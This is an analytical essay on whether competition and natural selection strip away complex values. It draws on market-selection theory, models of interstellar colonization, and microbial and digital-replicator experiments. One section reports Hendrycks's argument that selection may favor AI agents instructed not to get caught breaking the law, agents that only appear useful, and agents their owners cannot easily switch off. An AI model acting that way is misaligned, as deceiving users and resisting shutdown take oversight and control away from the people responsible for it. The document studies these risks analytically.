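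Attitudes to risk don't appear in the index. For each trader, multiply patience compounded over the years, the probability the trader gave to the events that actually happened, and the satisfaction one more unit of consumption would bring. An efficient market keeps the ratio between any two traders' products fixed. If the first two factors together shrink faster for trader A than for trader B, A's third factor has to rise relative to B's. B's third factor can't fall to zero, because B can't consume more than the whole economy produces. A's therefore has to rise without limit, which happens only as A's consumption approaches zero. The shape of A's preferences affects only how fast this happens.

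The proof assumes that nobody can steal and that markets are complete, so traders can bet on every possible event. It also assumes that the economy's total resources stay between fixed limits. Traders live forever, discount the future at a constant rate and maximize expected utility. As a trader's consumption falls toward zero, the value of one extra unit to that trader rises without limit.

Under these assumptions, complex values are not a handicap. A trader who spends her wealth on music and friendship survives as well as one who spends it on paperclips, provided she is as patient and accurate. The model is very crude, since it reduces each trader's values to the satisfaction she gets from a single good. But it shows that patience is the trait to look for, which the replicator example left implicit. Someone who wants to help people who are suffering now may be less willing to wait than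 someone who wants paperclips at any date, which would put her at a disadvantage.

The traders who vanish also made no mistake by their own standards, unless their beliefs were wrong. An impatient trader sells future consumption to get more today, which is what he prefers. A town that did the same would have excellent concerts early on but little influence over what came later.

Appetite matters again if the economy grows without limit, because agents that are harder to satisfy take an increasing share of consumption. Take two equally patient and accurate traders, one whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her consumption and another whose satisfaction rises with its square root. The second tires of extra wealth more slowly, so she is more willing to wait for a richer future. Each time the second trader's consumption grows a hundredfold, the first trader's grows only tenfold. If they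 start out equal, the first trader's share falls to 9 percent after the first such period and continues towards zero, even though her consumption keeps rising.

Incomplete markets can reverse the result about beliefs. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders save by buying the same asset. Their money doubles each period, but one trader believes it will triple. The optimist saves more because of his mistake, and the accurate trader has no way to bet against him. Her share of their combined wealth falls from half at the first date to 2.5 percent at the tenth.

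The theory also contains a penalty for complexity in beliefs, but no similar penalty for wanting more things. Among equally patient traders who all eventually learn the truth, those with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly, and the market drives them out, though far more gradually than in the 500-year example.

Even a goal that seems competitive can lose. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms that maximize the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. These firms pay out everything above a certain level, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts them, while firms that keep more of their earnings have a chance of lasting indefinitely. Maximizing dividends is a very simple goal, but it involves taking money out of the firm.

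### Colonists who burn their stars

In Hanson's 1998 model, where colonists launch seeds from star to star and the first to land keeps the star, selection favors speed. Suppose each colony at the frontier founded two new colonies on average. Descendants who gave up some of that surplus to spread faster, for example by launching sooner with fewer seeds, would pull ahead of the rest without dying out. Hanson infers that a stable frontier has no surplus left, so on average only one seed from each star survives there.

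Almost everything a frontier colony produces therefore goes into seeds that fail. In this model, making seeds tougher greatly improves their odds. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the trip, halving the danger per light-year raises that to one in a million, and halving it again raises it to one in a thousand. Launching a thousand of the toughest seeds would then work as well as launching a trillion ordinary ones. Colonists who kept some of their star's resources for music would be slower or launch fewer seeds, and others would reach the next star first.

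Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Frontier colonists have no use for resources that take a long time to exploit, which might include most of a star's light and mass. Slower colonists could live on these leftovers. Hanson says his limited treatment of later, slower waves of settlers is perhaps the paper's most serious gap. He also leaves out coordination between colonies and changes in values behind the frontier.

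Wei Dai raised a related doubt on a mailing list that year, suggesting that each region might concentrate its resources at its borders, where the competition is, and leave its interior almost untouched. Hanson (1998) replied that he doubted an interior would stay untouched for long, but that someone would have to work out a model to see.

The colonists' values can change more when selection acts over more generations. An advantage of 1 percent per generation makes one lineage only 3 percent larger than another after three generations, but about 21,000 times larger after a thousand. The short hops in Hanson's model matter so much because they produce many generations. Sandberg allows that competition might also change the strategies of settlers who fly straight to distant galaxies, despite going through few generations.

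### What competition might remove

Bostrom's 2004 paper on human evolution describes how prolonged competition could remove leisure and consciousness from a society of uploaded minds. Jokes, dancing and music may have survived among humans partly because doing them well is hard and shows off a person's health and talent. Minds that could prove their abilities more easily, perhaps with a certified test, would gain nothing from the display, and those that gave it up would have more time to work.

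Consciousness could disappear through outsourcing. An upload might find it cheaper to hire a specialized module for arithmetic than to do sums itself. It might then hire modules for language and for managing its personal affairs. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, so competition favors them over the unusual parts that make up a particular person. Eventually the economy might consist entirely of non-conscious modules that trade with one another and don't work for anyone conscious.

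Bostrom offered this as a possibility. It would not happen if the most efficient way to organize mental work involves minds roughly like ours, and nobody knows whether it does. Leisure is in more obvious danger than consciousness, because it takes time even if the mind enjoying it is efficient.

Competition can spread a way of life that few people would have chosen. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the rise of agriculture as its main historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. The example is stronger evidence about practices than about values, since a hunter-gatherer who took up farming to survive could still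 have preferred the old life.

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction, good or bad, that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks the present can mislead people about how likely this is. Countries now keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage, and he suggests strict limits on nuclear power as an example. They can do this because most people live well above subsistence and because technology changes too fast for selection to settle on the best practices for any one level of technology, but either condition could end.

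He also shows how to set a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. In his view, a world government, strong cooperation among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent one. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a world government a 50 percent chance, strong cooperation a 40 percent chance if there is no world government, and a strong advantage for defenders a 30 percent chance if there is neither. The chance of having none of the three is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 percent. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without them, its probability is at least that high. Anyone who wants to dismiss the possibility has to be very confident about at least one of the three.

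### Whether selection would reach the values of AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shape AI systems whatever their designers intend. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three, since companies customize them for different jobs, build new ones from old ones and copy the successful ones more.

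In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less careful companies tell theirs not to get caught. Agents given the second instruction have more options, so they will generally do better, and other companies will copy the instruction. Humans take decades to produce a new generation, but Hendrycks thinks AI systems might eventually go through many generations in minutes, so selection could change them a great deal within a human lifetime.

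Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish, by which he means that they spread their own information at the expense of others. An agent can be selfish in this sense without intending anything, and he includes many cases in which an AI takes over a person's job. Lewontin's conditions also don't determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks describes web browsers as an evolving population, and selection there gave users tabs and pop-up blockers because users decided which browsers succeeded. People choose among AI systems too, but he answers that they can reward only what they can see. An agent that only seems useful may spread as well as one that is useful, and so may one that its owner can't easily switch off.

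Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, makes the most direct case that selection simplifies values. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks evolution gave humans a "big mess" of habits and desires instead of a direct wish for descendants. These work in the environment that produced them but misfire in new ones. If conditions keep varying and changing, those who simply know that they want more descendants will be better at working out how to have them. Hanson expects our descendants, whether biological or artificial, to end up like this.

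He thinks politics would not prevent it. Under a democratic world government that controlled who could reproduce, selection would favor people who were good at influencing the government, and under a dictator it would favor people who pleased the dictator. He sees no escape except to stop evolution or nearly stop it. That would take a strong government over the whole civilization, and he thinks it would risk slow decay. He qualified this the same day, saying that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some of them the behavior that maximizes reproduction might also serve other values, though such an outcome could be hard to maintain.

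Hanson gives a reason why a simple goal could be more useful than a messy one, which most versions of the claim lack. But his argument is about what guides an agent's choices, and an agent can be guided by how many descendants it will leave without wanting descendants for their own sake. Someone who wants concerts to be held in a million years also has reason to ask how to leave the most descendants who will hold them. As long as she acts on the answer, she does as well under selection as someone who wants only descendants.

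Buhler argues in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* that some values encourage expansion more than others, so whoever ends up with the most territory will probably hold the more expansionist ones. He calls this trivially true and is unsure how much it matters. He expects selection within a civilization to have much more effect than selection between civilizations, unless the civilization fixes its values early. The main objection he considers is that agents with gentler values would also expand first, to avoid losing the race, and pursue those values later.

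One reader thought the effect was fairly weak within our own civilization, and said the people now competing to control advanced AI seem more expansionist than average, but not drastically. Buhler replied that he expects the strongest selection in a race to expand through space, which hasn't started.

### Keeping values while copying the winner

Buhler considers an objection that applies the strategy-stealing assumption to many generations. In Shulman's comparison of two civilizations, waiting to enjoy the resources slowed the colonizers by about a trillionth. If agents can wait with so little loss of speed, competition determines how everyone behaves during the race but doesn't affect what the survivors want afterwards.

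Putting off concerts works very well if the competition to grow eventually ends. A town that reinvested everything for 500 years would own half of the total, and could then spend about 120 times as much each year on concerts as the town that had always held them. But in year 501, it would have the same reason to keep waiting. A limit on growth, such as running out of reachable galaxies, would give it a time to stop waiting. Without a limit, it might wait forever, and its love of music would have no effect. Assadi compares goals that no longer serve a purpose to the feet of whales' ancestors, which disappeared.

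An impatient trader in Blume and Easley's market can see what the patient traders are doing and is free to copy them, but he doesn't want to. At a patience of 0.95 per year, a concert a hundred years from now is worth about 0.6 percent of one tonight. Copying the patient traders would mean giving up most of what he cares about, so it wouldn't make sense unless he had some reason to care about the distant future. A town also needs its citizens to keep agreeing to wait.

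Copying errors are a separate danger. Suppose the town's probes copy themselves for a thousand generations, and each new copy has a small chance of losing the town's values and wanting only to grow. Once a copy loses those values, its descendants never regain them. The table shows how many probes would still hold the town's values at the end.

| Chance of an error per copy | If altered probes grow no faster | If altered probes grow 1% faster per generation |
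|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.02% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 32% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.8% |

If altered probes have no advantage, errors just add up, and careful copying keeps them rare. But if altered probes have even a slight advantage, each error starts a growing population, and more accurate copying only delays the takeover. Making errors a thousand times rarer delays it by about 700 generations. How much is lost by waiting therefore matters as much as how accurate the copies are. If Shulman's estimate of a trillionth is right, altered probes would gain almost nothing in a thousand generations, and the middle column applies.

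Besides error correction, which Shulman also relied on, Assadi gives other reasons to think advanced AI could preserve values better than people have. AI systems don't have to age and die, so they needn't hand over to successors who disagree with them. If their goals do drift, someone may be able to restore an earlier version. This would also stop altered copies from multiplying, provided someone found those copies before they were strong enough to resist.

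Error correction preserves a file, but a competitor that keeps improving has to change the file. It will design successors more capable than itself, and it needs to check that they share its values. The town can postpone its concerts until the race is over, but it can't postpone this check. If checking took up a fifth of the town's return, the town would end up with 0.8 percent after 500 years, even if it held no concerts. An agent that wanted its own successors to hold power, but didn't care what they valued, could skip the check and grow at the full 5 percent.

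Countries have sometimes gained influence in a similar way. Britain lost control of its American colonies, but they carried its language and much of its law across a continent. A government that founded only colonies it could control might have kept them loyal but spread less of its culture.

An agent that likes power but wants to stay in control itself has to check its successors as carefully as the town does, so this argument doesn't apply to it. An agent that checks nothing will have descendants less and less like itself, so its values won't last either. Competition might therefore favor agents that check enough for their successors to resemble them, but less than a perfectionist would want. Values could then keep changing for as long as agents kept redesigning themselves, without necessarily becoming simple. How much they changed would depend on how much time and effort a reliable check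 takes, which nobody has measured for agents more capable than people.

Some values also forbid the behavior needed to win. A commenter on Buhler's post imagines that the most advanced technology requires computer programs that suffer. A civilization that objected to creating them couldn't postpone acting on its values, because the harm would happen while the technology was being developed. The commenter argues that such a civilization could still reach the most advanced technology if there were another way to get there, but would otherwise lose to civilizations that don't object.

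## Microbes and molecules in which the faster copier takes over

A bacterium that divides every half hour goes through a thousand generations in three weeks, so biologists can watch a small difference in growth rate eliminate a whole population. Such experiments show which traits win when only growth counts, but they don't settle whether a microbe can represent an agent with values.

### Two species on one food supply

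In the 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause asked in *The Struggle for Existence* whether two species that eat the same food would reach a balance or whether one would eliminate the other. Mathematicians had already predicted that a species with any advantage would drive the other out completely. Gause thought this was hard to check in nature because a species that loses in one spot may win in a slightly different one nearby.

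He used *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*, single-celled creatures that eat bacteria. He put 20 of each into a tube with 5 cubic centimeters of salt solution and a measured dose of bacteria, which could not multiply there. Every day he stirred the tube, took out a tenth of the liquid to count the animals, and replaced the rest with fresh food. Every other day he also washed out the waste. He ran 21 tubes for 25 days, some with a single species and some with a pair.

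He then repeated the contest in a medium that suited both species better and contained less food.

| | *P. aurelia* | *P. caudatum* |
|---|---|---|
| Growth coefficient | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| Largest population when alone (units of volume) | 105 | 64 |
| Population in the mixed tube on day 5 | 65 | 25 |

Gause compared volumes because *P. aurelia* is less than half the size of *P. caudatum*. Each unit of *P. caudatum* volume ate as much as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*. On day 5, the mixed population was therefore eating as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia* would, which is about the most the food could support. From then on, either species could grow only at the other's expense. *P. aurelia* kept growing, and *P. caudatum* died out.

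According to the general ecological rule of competitive exclusion, two species limited by the same single resource in a constant environment cannot coexist indefinitely. In Gause's tubes, the losing species' numbers fell to zero, so it was displaced rather than just reduced to a smaller share.

Neither species is obviously simpler than the other, so simplicity doesn't explain the result. Gause thought *P. aurelia* did better because it tolerated the waste products of the bacteria he used as food. Its faster growth also depended on the conditions. *The influence of biologically conditioned media* (Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov, 1934) reports other experiments in which *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* resisted waste better.

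The reversal was even clearer in an earlier, less careful series of experiments. Gause grew *P. caudatum* with another single-celled animal, *Stylonychia*. In a thin oatmeal broth, each *Stylonychia* took up as much room as 5.5 *Paramecium*. In a thicker broth with wild bacteria, *Paramecium* held back *Stylonychia* and was hardly affected by it. Gause blamed his loose control of the conditions and then worked to improve it.

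### The species that can live on least

A chemostat is a vessel with a steady inflow of fresh nutrients and an equal outflow of the mixed contents, microbes included. *Dynamics of the stochastic chemostat with Monod-Haldane response function* traces the theory of how microbes interact in it to work from 1950. The usual formula for how fast a species grows is

growth rate = m × S ÷ (K + S)

Here S is the nutrient level in the vessel, m is the fastest the species can grow, and K is the nutrient level at which it grows half that fast. The outflow removes a fraction D of the contents every hour. A population holds steady when its growth rate equals D, which happens at

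break-even level = K × D ÷ (m − D)

A species growing alone eats the nutrient down to its break-even level and then stops increasing. If two species share the vessel, the one with the lower break-even level can keep growing after the nutrient has become too scarce for the other, and the outflow then washes the other species away.

Suppose species A has m = 1.0 and K = 0.5, while species B has m = 0.6 and K = 0.1. A grows faster than B when nutrients are plentiful but slower when they are scarce.

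| Outflow rate (D) | A's break-even level | B's break-even level | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.05 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 0.55 | 0.61 | 1.1 | A |

At an outflow of 0.2, B eats the nutrient down to 0.05. A then grows at about 0.09 per hour but loses 0.2 per hour, so its population halves about every six hours. At an outflow of 0.55, the nutrient settles at 0.61, and B's population halves about every 20 hours. Only the speed of the pump differs between the two cases; the species are the same, and so is whatever makes one of them simpler.

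The replicator equation takes each type's growth rate as given, but in a chemostat the competitors change one another's growth rates by eating from a shared food supply. The winner can displace the loser without attacking it, by using the supply until too little is left for the loser to replace its losses. The copying machine could displace the town in the same way if both drew on a supply that neither owned.

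Hansen and Hubbell (1980) tested the theory in *Single-Nutrient Microbial Competition*. They measured m and K for each strain of bacteria grown alone, predicted the winner, and then grew the strains together in a chemostat where the scarce nutrient was tryptophan, an amino acid. In one contest the outflow was 0.06 per hour:

| | *Escherichia coli* | *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest growth (m, per hour) | 0.81 | 0.91 |
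| K (micrograms per liter) | 3 | 310 |
| Break-even level (micrograms per liter) | 0.24 | 21.9 |
| Result | Won | Lost |

*Pseudomonas* had the higher maximum growth rate but lost because it needed about 90 times as much tryptophan to break even. In a second contest, two strains of *E. coli* had the same K, and the one with the higher maximum growth rate won. When Hansen and Hubbell added a drug that equalized the two strains' break-even levels, both survived throughout the experiment.

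Temperature can decide the winner too. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* reports contests between two algae, *Asterionella* and *Synedra*, that both need silicate. The theory predicted from their growth rates that *Asterionella* would win below 20°C and *Synedra* above it, and both predictions held. At exactly 20°C their measured silicate needs did not differ significantly, but *Synedra* won from every starting mixture, so a difference too small to measure may have decided the contest.

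### RNA that lost its genes

These contests were all between types that stayed more or less the same, but the simplification version of the claim is about change within a lineage. The best-known evidence of such change comes from Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*. They worked with the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In nature this RNA carries genes for the virus's coat and for part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. In the test tube the researchers supplied purified replicase, so the RNA no longer needed those genes and only had to follow what they called "the Biblical injunction, multiply".

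The experiment had three steps:

1. Mix the RNA with replicase and chemical building blocks, and let copying run for 20 minutes.
2. Move about a twelfth of the mixture to a fresh tube that contains replicase and building blocks but no RNA.
3. Repeat for 74 transfers, cutting the copying time in stages from 20 minutes to 5.

Each transfer left more than nine-tenths of the RNA behind. A type of molecule therefore had to multiply about twelvefold in every tube to keep its numbers from falling, and by the end it had only 5 minutes to do so.

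After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could make a working virus. By the 74th, the molecule was only 17 percent of its original length, and the replicase was assembling RNA 2.6 times as fast. It therefore made about 15 times as many molecules per minute (2.6 ÷ 0.17).

According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of the virus's genes but kept the part that the replicase recognizes. Random fragments of the viral RNA cannot complete the copying process, so the final RNA was more than a leftover fragment. Samples that Mills and colleagues froze during the experiment show the molecule getting smaller in steps. This is a very clear case of simplification in a single lineage under constant pressure to copy quickly.

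The short molecule was copied faster only because the experimenters supplied replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. It could not make replicase itself, nor the coat it would need to reach a new bacterium. In the wild, the full-length RNA would therefore outcompete it.

Selection for copying can also favor new features when they help a molecule get copied in its environment. The same review describes a version of the experiment with ethidium bromide, a chemical that interferes with copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had acquired three mutations and resisted the chemical better than the original. The 2026 review *Protein engineering* explains that bioengineers now use this principle. If they make copying depend on some property, evolution can improve that property.

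The enzyme also affects how easily short copiers arise. *In vitro characterisation of the MS2 RNA polymerase complex reveals host factors* compared Qβ's replicase with that of another bacterial virus, MS2, in tubes without added RNA. Short, rapidly multiplying RNAs appeared within about 10 minutes with the Qβ enzyme, but none had appeared after 75 minutes with the MS2 enzyme.

### Parasites among computer programs

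The ecologist Thomas Ray found shortened copiers among computer programs as well. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and he put a single copy into the memory. The simulator gave each program turns on the processor and introduced random errors. Once the memory was 80 percent full, the simulator began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most mistakes.

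Shorter programs usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One kind began with a single flipped bit. Each program measured its own length by looking for a marker at its end, and the flipped bit turned the marker for the copying routine into an end marker. The altered program therefore measured its length as 45 instructions, and its offspring had no copying routine. Tierra stopped programs from overwriting one another but let them run one another's code, so the offspring used a neighbor's routine to copy themselves.

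These parasites had little more than half as much code to copy as their hosts, and they spread. But when hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find a copying routine close enough in memory. They made errors, the simulator deleted them, and the hosts recovered. A parasite in Tierra could not copy itself without a host, just as Spiegelman's RNA could not be copied without replicase.

Longer programs also had successes. Some hosts of 79 instructions resisted the original parasites, until a parasite of 51 instructions got around their defense. An 80-instruction program then appeared. When a parasite borrowed its copying routine, this program took over the parasite's processor and used it to make more copies of itself. Programs of this kind drove the parasites to extinction, but 61-instruction programs that could copy themselves only in groups later replaced them. Cheats of 27 instructions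 then invaded those groups.

Whether short programs had an advantage in the first place depended on how Ray shared out the processor. If every program gets turns of the same length, one with half as many instructions can finish a copy in about half as many turns. In one such test, Ray started with hosts of 20 different sizes, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest were left. He also tried two other rules:

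| Length of each turn | What happened |
|---|---|
| The same for every program | Small parasites multiplied |
| In proportion to the program's length | Programs of about 80 instructions gave way to ones of 400 to 800 |
| More than in proportion to its length | Sizes usually rose into the upper hundreds; in one run they passed 23,000 |

Under the middle rule, the change began after 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions and then took only one or two million. Competition among copiers made them shorter when length slowed them down and longer when it didn't.

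The two experiments also simplified the copiers without simplifying any goal. Selection favored making more copies throughout, and the RNA and the parasites lost equipment that had once served that purpose. An agent might similarly shed a department it no longer needed and still want everything it had wanted before. Such a loss would be evidence that competition simplifies values only if the agent had cared about the lost part for its own sake.

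### Growing fast by wasting food

Copiers can also speed up by using their food inefficiently. Cells break down sugar to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior* reports that baker's yeast gets about 32 units of ATP per unit of glucose from respiration, which uses oxygen, but only 2 from fermentation. Fermentation is far faster, however. There is a physical reason to expect such a trade-off between speed and yield, at least near the maximum yield. As *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* explains, the more of a reaction's energy a cell captures, the less is left to drive the reaction forward.

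Suppose 1,000 cells share a million units of sugar. A respiring cell uses one unit an hour and makes 32 units of ATP. A fermenting cell uses 20 units an hour and makes 40. Ignoring any new cells that they produce, each cell gets the following amount of ATP before the sugar runs out:

| Cells in the tube | Each respiring cell | Each fermenting cell |
|---|---|---|
| All respire | 32,000 | – |
| 999 respire, 1 ferments | 31,400 | 39,300 |
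| All ferment | – | 2,000 |

The single fermenting cell does better than its neighbors, and its wastefulness harms each of them only slightly. If its descendants take over, every cell ends up with a sixteenth of what it would have had if all had respired.

Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, used simulations and biochemical evidence to argue that cells that use food quickly but wastefully may gain the advantage whenever cells share a food supply. They described slow, efficient use as a form of cooperation, which may evolve where cells stay near their relatives. The chemostat formula is consistent with their argument, because the break-even level depends on K, m and D but not on how many cells a species makes from its food. If species A needed ten times as much nutrient to build each cell, it would still win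 at an outflow of 0.55, but the vessel would end up with a tenth as many cells.

The outcome resembles an arms race, but the wasteful cells need not be simpler than the efficient ones. Baker's yeast can both respire and ferment. While sugar is plentiful, it mostly ferments, which lets it compete at full speed but leaves alcohol behind. It can respire that alcohol after the sugar is gone.

Fast-growing strains do not always have low yields. *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* notes that some experiments have found no trade-off between growth rate and yield. *Laboratory evolution reveals a two-dimensional rate-yield tradeoff in microbial metabolism* suggests one reason. Strains that grow equally fast can take up different amounts of glucose, and those that take up more grow less per unit. These less efficient strains could improve their yield without slowing down,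 and they face the trade-off only once they are as efficient as possible at their current growth rate. According to *Metabolic enzyme cost explains variable trade-offs between microbial growth rate and yield*, selection can also favor efficiency in isolated places with limited food, where success depends on the total number of offspring the food can support.

### Cheats that bring down the population

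Microbes can also save effort by leaving shared work to others. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by gathering in groups of tens of thousands of cells. A small minority become tough spores, and the rest die or stay as they are. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes mutants, which biologists call cheats, that make few spores in groups of their own kind but more than their share in mixed groups.

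Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed cheats with normal cells and put them through repeated rounds of starvation, spore formation and regrowth. Some cheats persisted alongside the normal cells. Others outcompeted the normal cells in every round until too few were left to do the shared work, and the number of spores crashed. The crash sometimes wiped out the cheats and sometimes the entire population. A copying machine that relied on a town for spare parts would be in similar danger if it displaced the town before it could make the parts itself.

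Competition affects some cooperative traits differently from others. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) followed four such traits in *Myxococcus* through repeated population bottlenecks, which let only some of the cells found the next generation. Severe bottlenecks favored growth and building spore-bearing structures, but not hunting prey or germinating.

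In most laboratory cultures, cheats can stop a population from growing without making it disappear, since nothing removes the cells already there. Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster, in *Putting theory to the test*, used a chemostat so that a population that stopped growing would wash out. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on gelatin. The bacteria have to release enzymes that cut the gelatin into pieces small enough to absorb, and any nearby cell can absorb the pieces. The cheats were mutants that could not respond to the chemical signal for making the enzymes.

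The cheats hardly grew on gelatin by themselves. When they started as 1 percent of a mixed culture, they rose to 4.3 percent in 36 hours. In both chemostat runs that started with only normal cells, the population settled at a steady density, although 3 to 5 percent of the cells had become cheats by the end. In four other chemostats, cheats made up 10 percent of the starting cells. Three of those four populations fell below the level the instruments could detect within about eight days after the flow was turned on.

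The paper's mathematical model explains the collapse. Normal cells spend a fraction of their energy making enzymes, so at any food level they grow more slowly than cheats by that fraction. The outflow was 0.12 per hour. If the fraction is 10 percent, normal cells hold steady only when there is enough food for cheats to grow at 0.12 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.133 per hour, which means the cheats are still increasing. No food level keeps both types steady, and the normal cells' share keeps falling. Fewer normal cells make less enzyme, so less gelatin is digested. Eventually there is too little digested gelatin for even the cheats to keep up with the outflow.

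Cheats reached about 80 percent of the population in three of the four chemostats, more than the model predicted. Lynn and colleagues suspected that new mutations had made some cheats grow even faster. In the fourth chemostat, the cheats dwindled. The researchers extended their model to include a normal cell that acquires a mutation for faster growth, which could let cells that still did the shared work overtake the cheats. Even in the fourth chemostat, the population's density had fallen to about a sixth of what normal cells maintained on their own.

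## Microbes that survive against faster or cheating rivals

Dozens of species of phytoplankton can share a small volume of lake or sea water, far more than the laboratory contests would suggest. Phytoplankton are drifting algae and other microbes that live on sunlight and dissolved nutrients, and they mostly need the same carbon dioxide, nitrogen, phosphorus, sulfur and minerals. These nutrients run short in summer, so competition should be severe, and competitive exclusion implies that one species should eliminate the others.

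Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, used this puzzle to look for the conditions under which competitive exclusion fails. The exclusion principle follows mathematically from its assumptions, so wherever its prediction is wrong, at least one assumption must be false.

| Assumption | How real waters can break it | Hutchinson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions stay the same until one species has won | Seasons change which species grows best | The main explanation |
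| The water is uniform | Light fades with depth | Minor in well-stirred water |
| Predators don't affect the contest | A predator may hold back the stronger competitor | Allows some coexistence |
| Competitors don't help one another | A weaker species may release vitamins that a stronger one needs | Almost certainly happens |
| No newcomers arrive | Algae from the shore and lakebed may restock open water every year | Could explain much of the variety in lakes, but not in oceans |

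He doubted that predators and vitamins could keep dozens of species together, so he explained their coexistence mostly by changing conditions. The outcome depends on how long exclusion takes compared with how long conditions last. In a steady laboratory culture, one bacterial species can exclude another before anything changes. Plankton reproduce over days or weeks, so the season may change before one species excludes the rest.

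For example, a species with one cell per liter in the top meter of a one-square-kilometer lake has a billion cells. If a bad season halves its numbers every ten days, about two million cells remain after 90 days, and the species can recover when conditions improve. After 300 days, about one cell would remain. Even if some cells survive each bad season, the species will still disappear, more slowly, unless it regains all its losses in the good season.

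Hutchinson saw a difficulty with this explanation. If species survive only because the weather keeps interrupting their competition, accidents should often wipe some of them out. But sediments in Linsley Pond, Connecticut, show that the same common algae lived together for very long periods. Later research confirmed that outside disturbances can let many species coexist, though ecologists have proposed several other explanations.

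### Three strains and no best competitor

Exclusion also requires one competitor to be better than all the others, and some groups of rivals have no such member. Three strains of *E. coli* form a cycle like the game of rock–paper–scissors:

- Poisonous cells carry genes for colicin, a protein that kills other *E. coli*, and for immunity to it. A few of them burst and release the poison.
- Sensitive cells grow fastest, but colicin kills them.
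- Resistant cells have a mutation in a surface protein that colicin needs in order to attack. The same protein helps take in food, so they grow more slowly than sensitive cells. They still grow faster than poisonous cells, which have to maintain the extra genes.

Poisonous cells therefore beat sensitive ones, sensitive cells beat resistant ones, and resistant cells beat poisonous ones. Over one day in liquid, resistant cells doubled 0.59 times as often as sensitive cells, but 1.91 times as often as poisonous cells.

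In a 2002 study, biologists at Stanford and Yale grew all three together for a week, or about 66 generations. Each day they moved a sample to fresh food in one of three ways.

| Environment | Daily transfer | Strains they could still detect at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Still plate | Press the plate once onto velvet, then press a fresh plate onto the same velvet, so that each patch keeps its place | All three |
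| Mixed plate | Press the old plate several times at different angles first | Resistant only |
| Shaken flask | Move a little of the liquid to a new flask | Resistant only |

On the still plate, poisonous patches spread into sensitive ones, resistant patches spread into poisonous ones, and sensitive cells appeared to displace resistant ones. On the mixed plate, the poison reached sensitive cells everywhere. Once they were gone, nothing could outgrow the resistant cells, which then eliminated the poisonous ones. The mixed plate is the most informative comparison because it had the same surface and food as the still plate.

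*Spatial structure*, a 2026 review, explains why poison works better on a surface. In a stirred flask, every survivor benefits when the poison kills a sensitive cell, including survivors that did not make any. On a surface, the cells that make the poison are next to the space it clears and can grow into it.

Staying in place doesn't always keep all three types alive. The Stanford and Yale group's computer model predicted that the cycle would collapse, even on a surface, if resistance or making poison burdened cells too much or too little. Survival also depends on food. In the small habitats of *Nutrient-responsive regulation determines biodiversity in a colicin-mediated bacterial community*, sensitive cells nearly died out in two kinds of growth medium but grew close to poisonous cells in a third. In the mathematical model of *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors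 games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007), all three types survive if individuals move slowly, but only one survives if they move too fast.

*Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* describes three engineered strains in a cycle, each with a poison that kills the next, in which the weakest strain came to dominate. Because the weakest strain hardly harms its victim, the victim is free to kill the strain that poisons the weakest one.

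Strains survived on the still plate even though each patch was open to invasion, because they gained new ground as they lost old ground. If towns survived in this way, there would always be a town somewhere, but any particular town would probably be overrun.

### Efficient yeast and wasteful yeast

Fast but wasteful fermenting cells can outcompete efficient ones when they share food. MacLean and Gudelj (2006), in *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast*, tested whether the wasteful cells always eliminate the efficient ones. They grew an efficient "cooperator" strain with a wasteful "cheater" that was genetically the same except in how it broke down glucose. Depending on how the environment varied in space and time, the two strains could coexist or one could eliminate the other. Using mathematical models, they attributed both results to the trade-off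 between speed and efficiency and to the partly broken-down food that cells produce.

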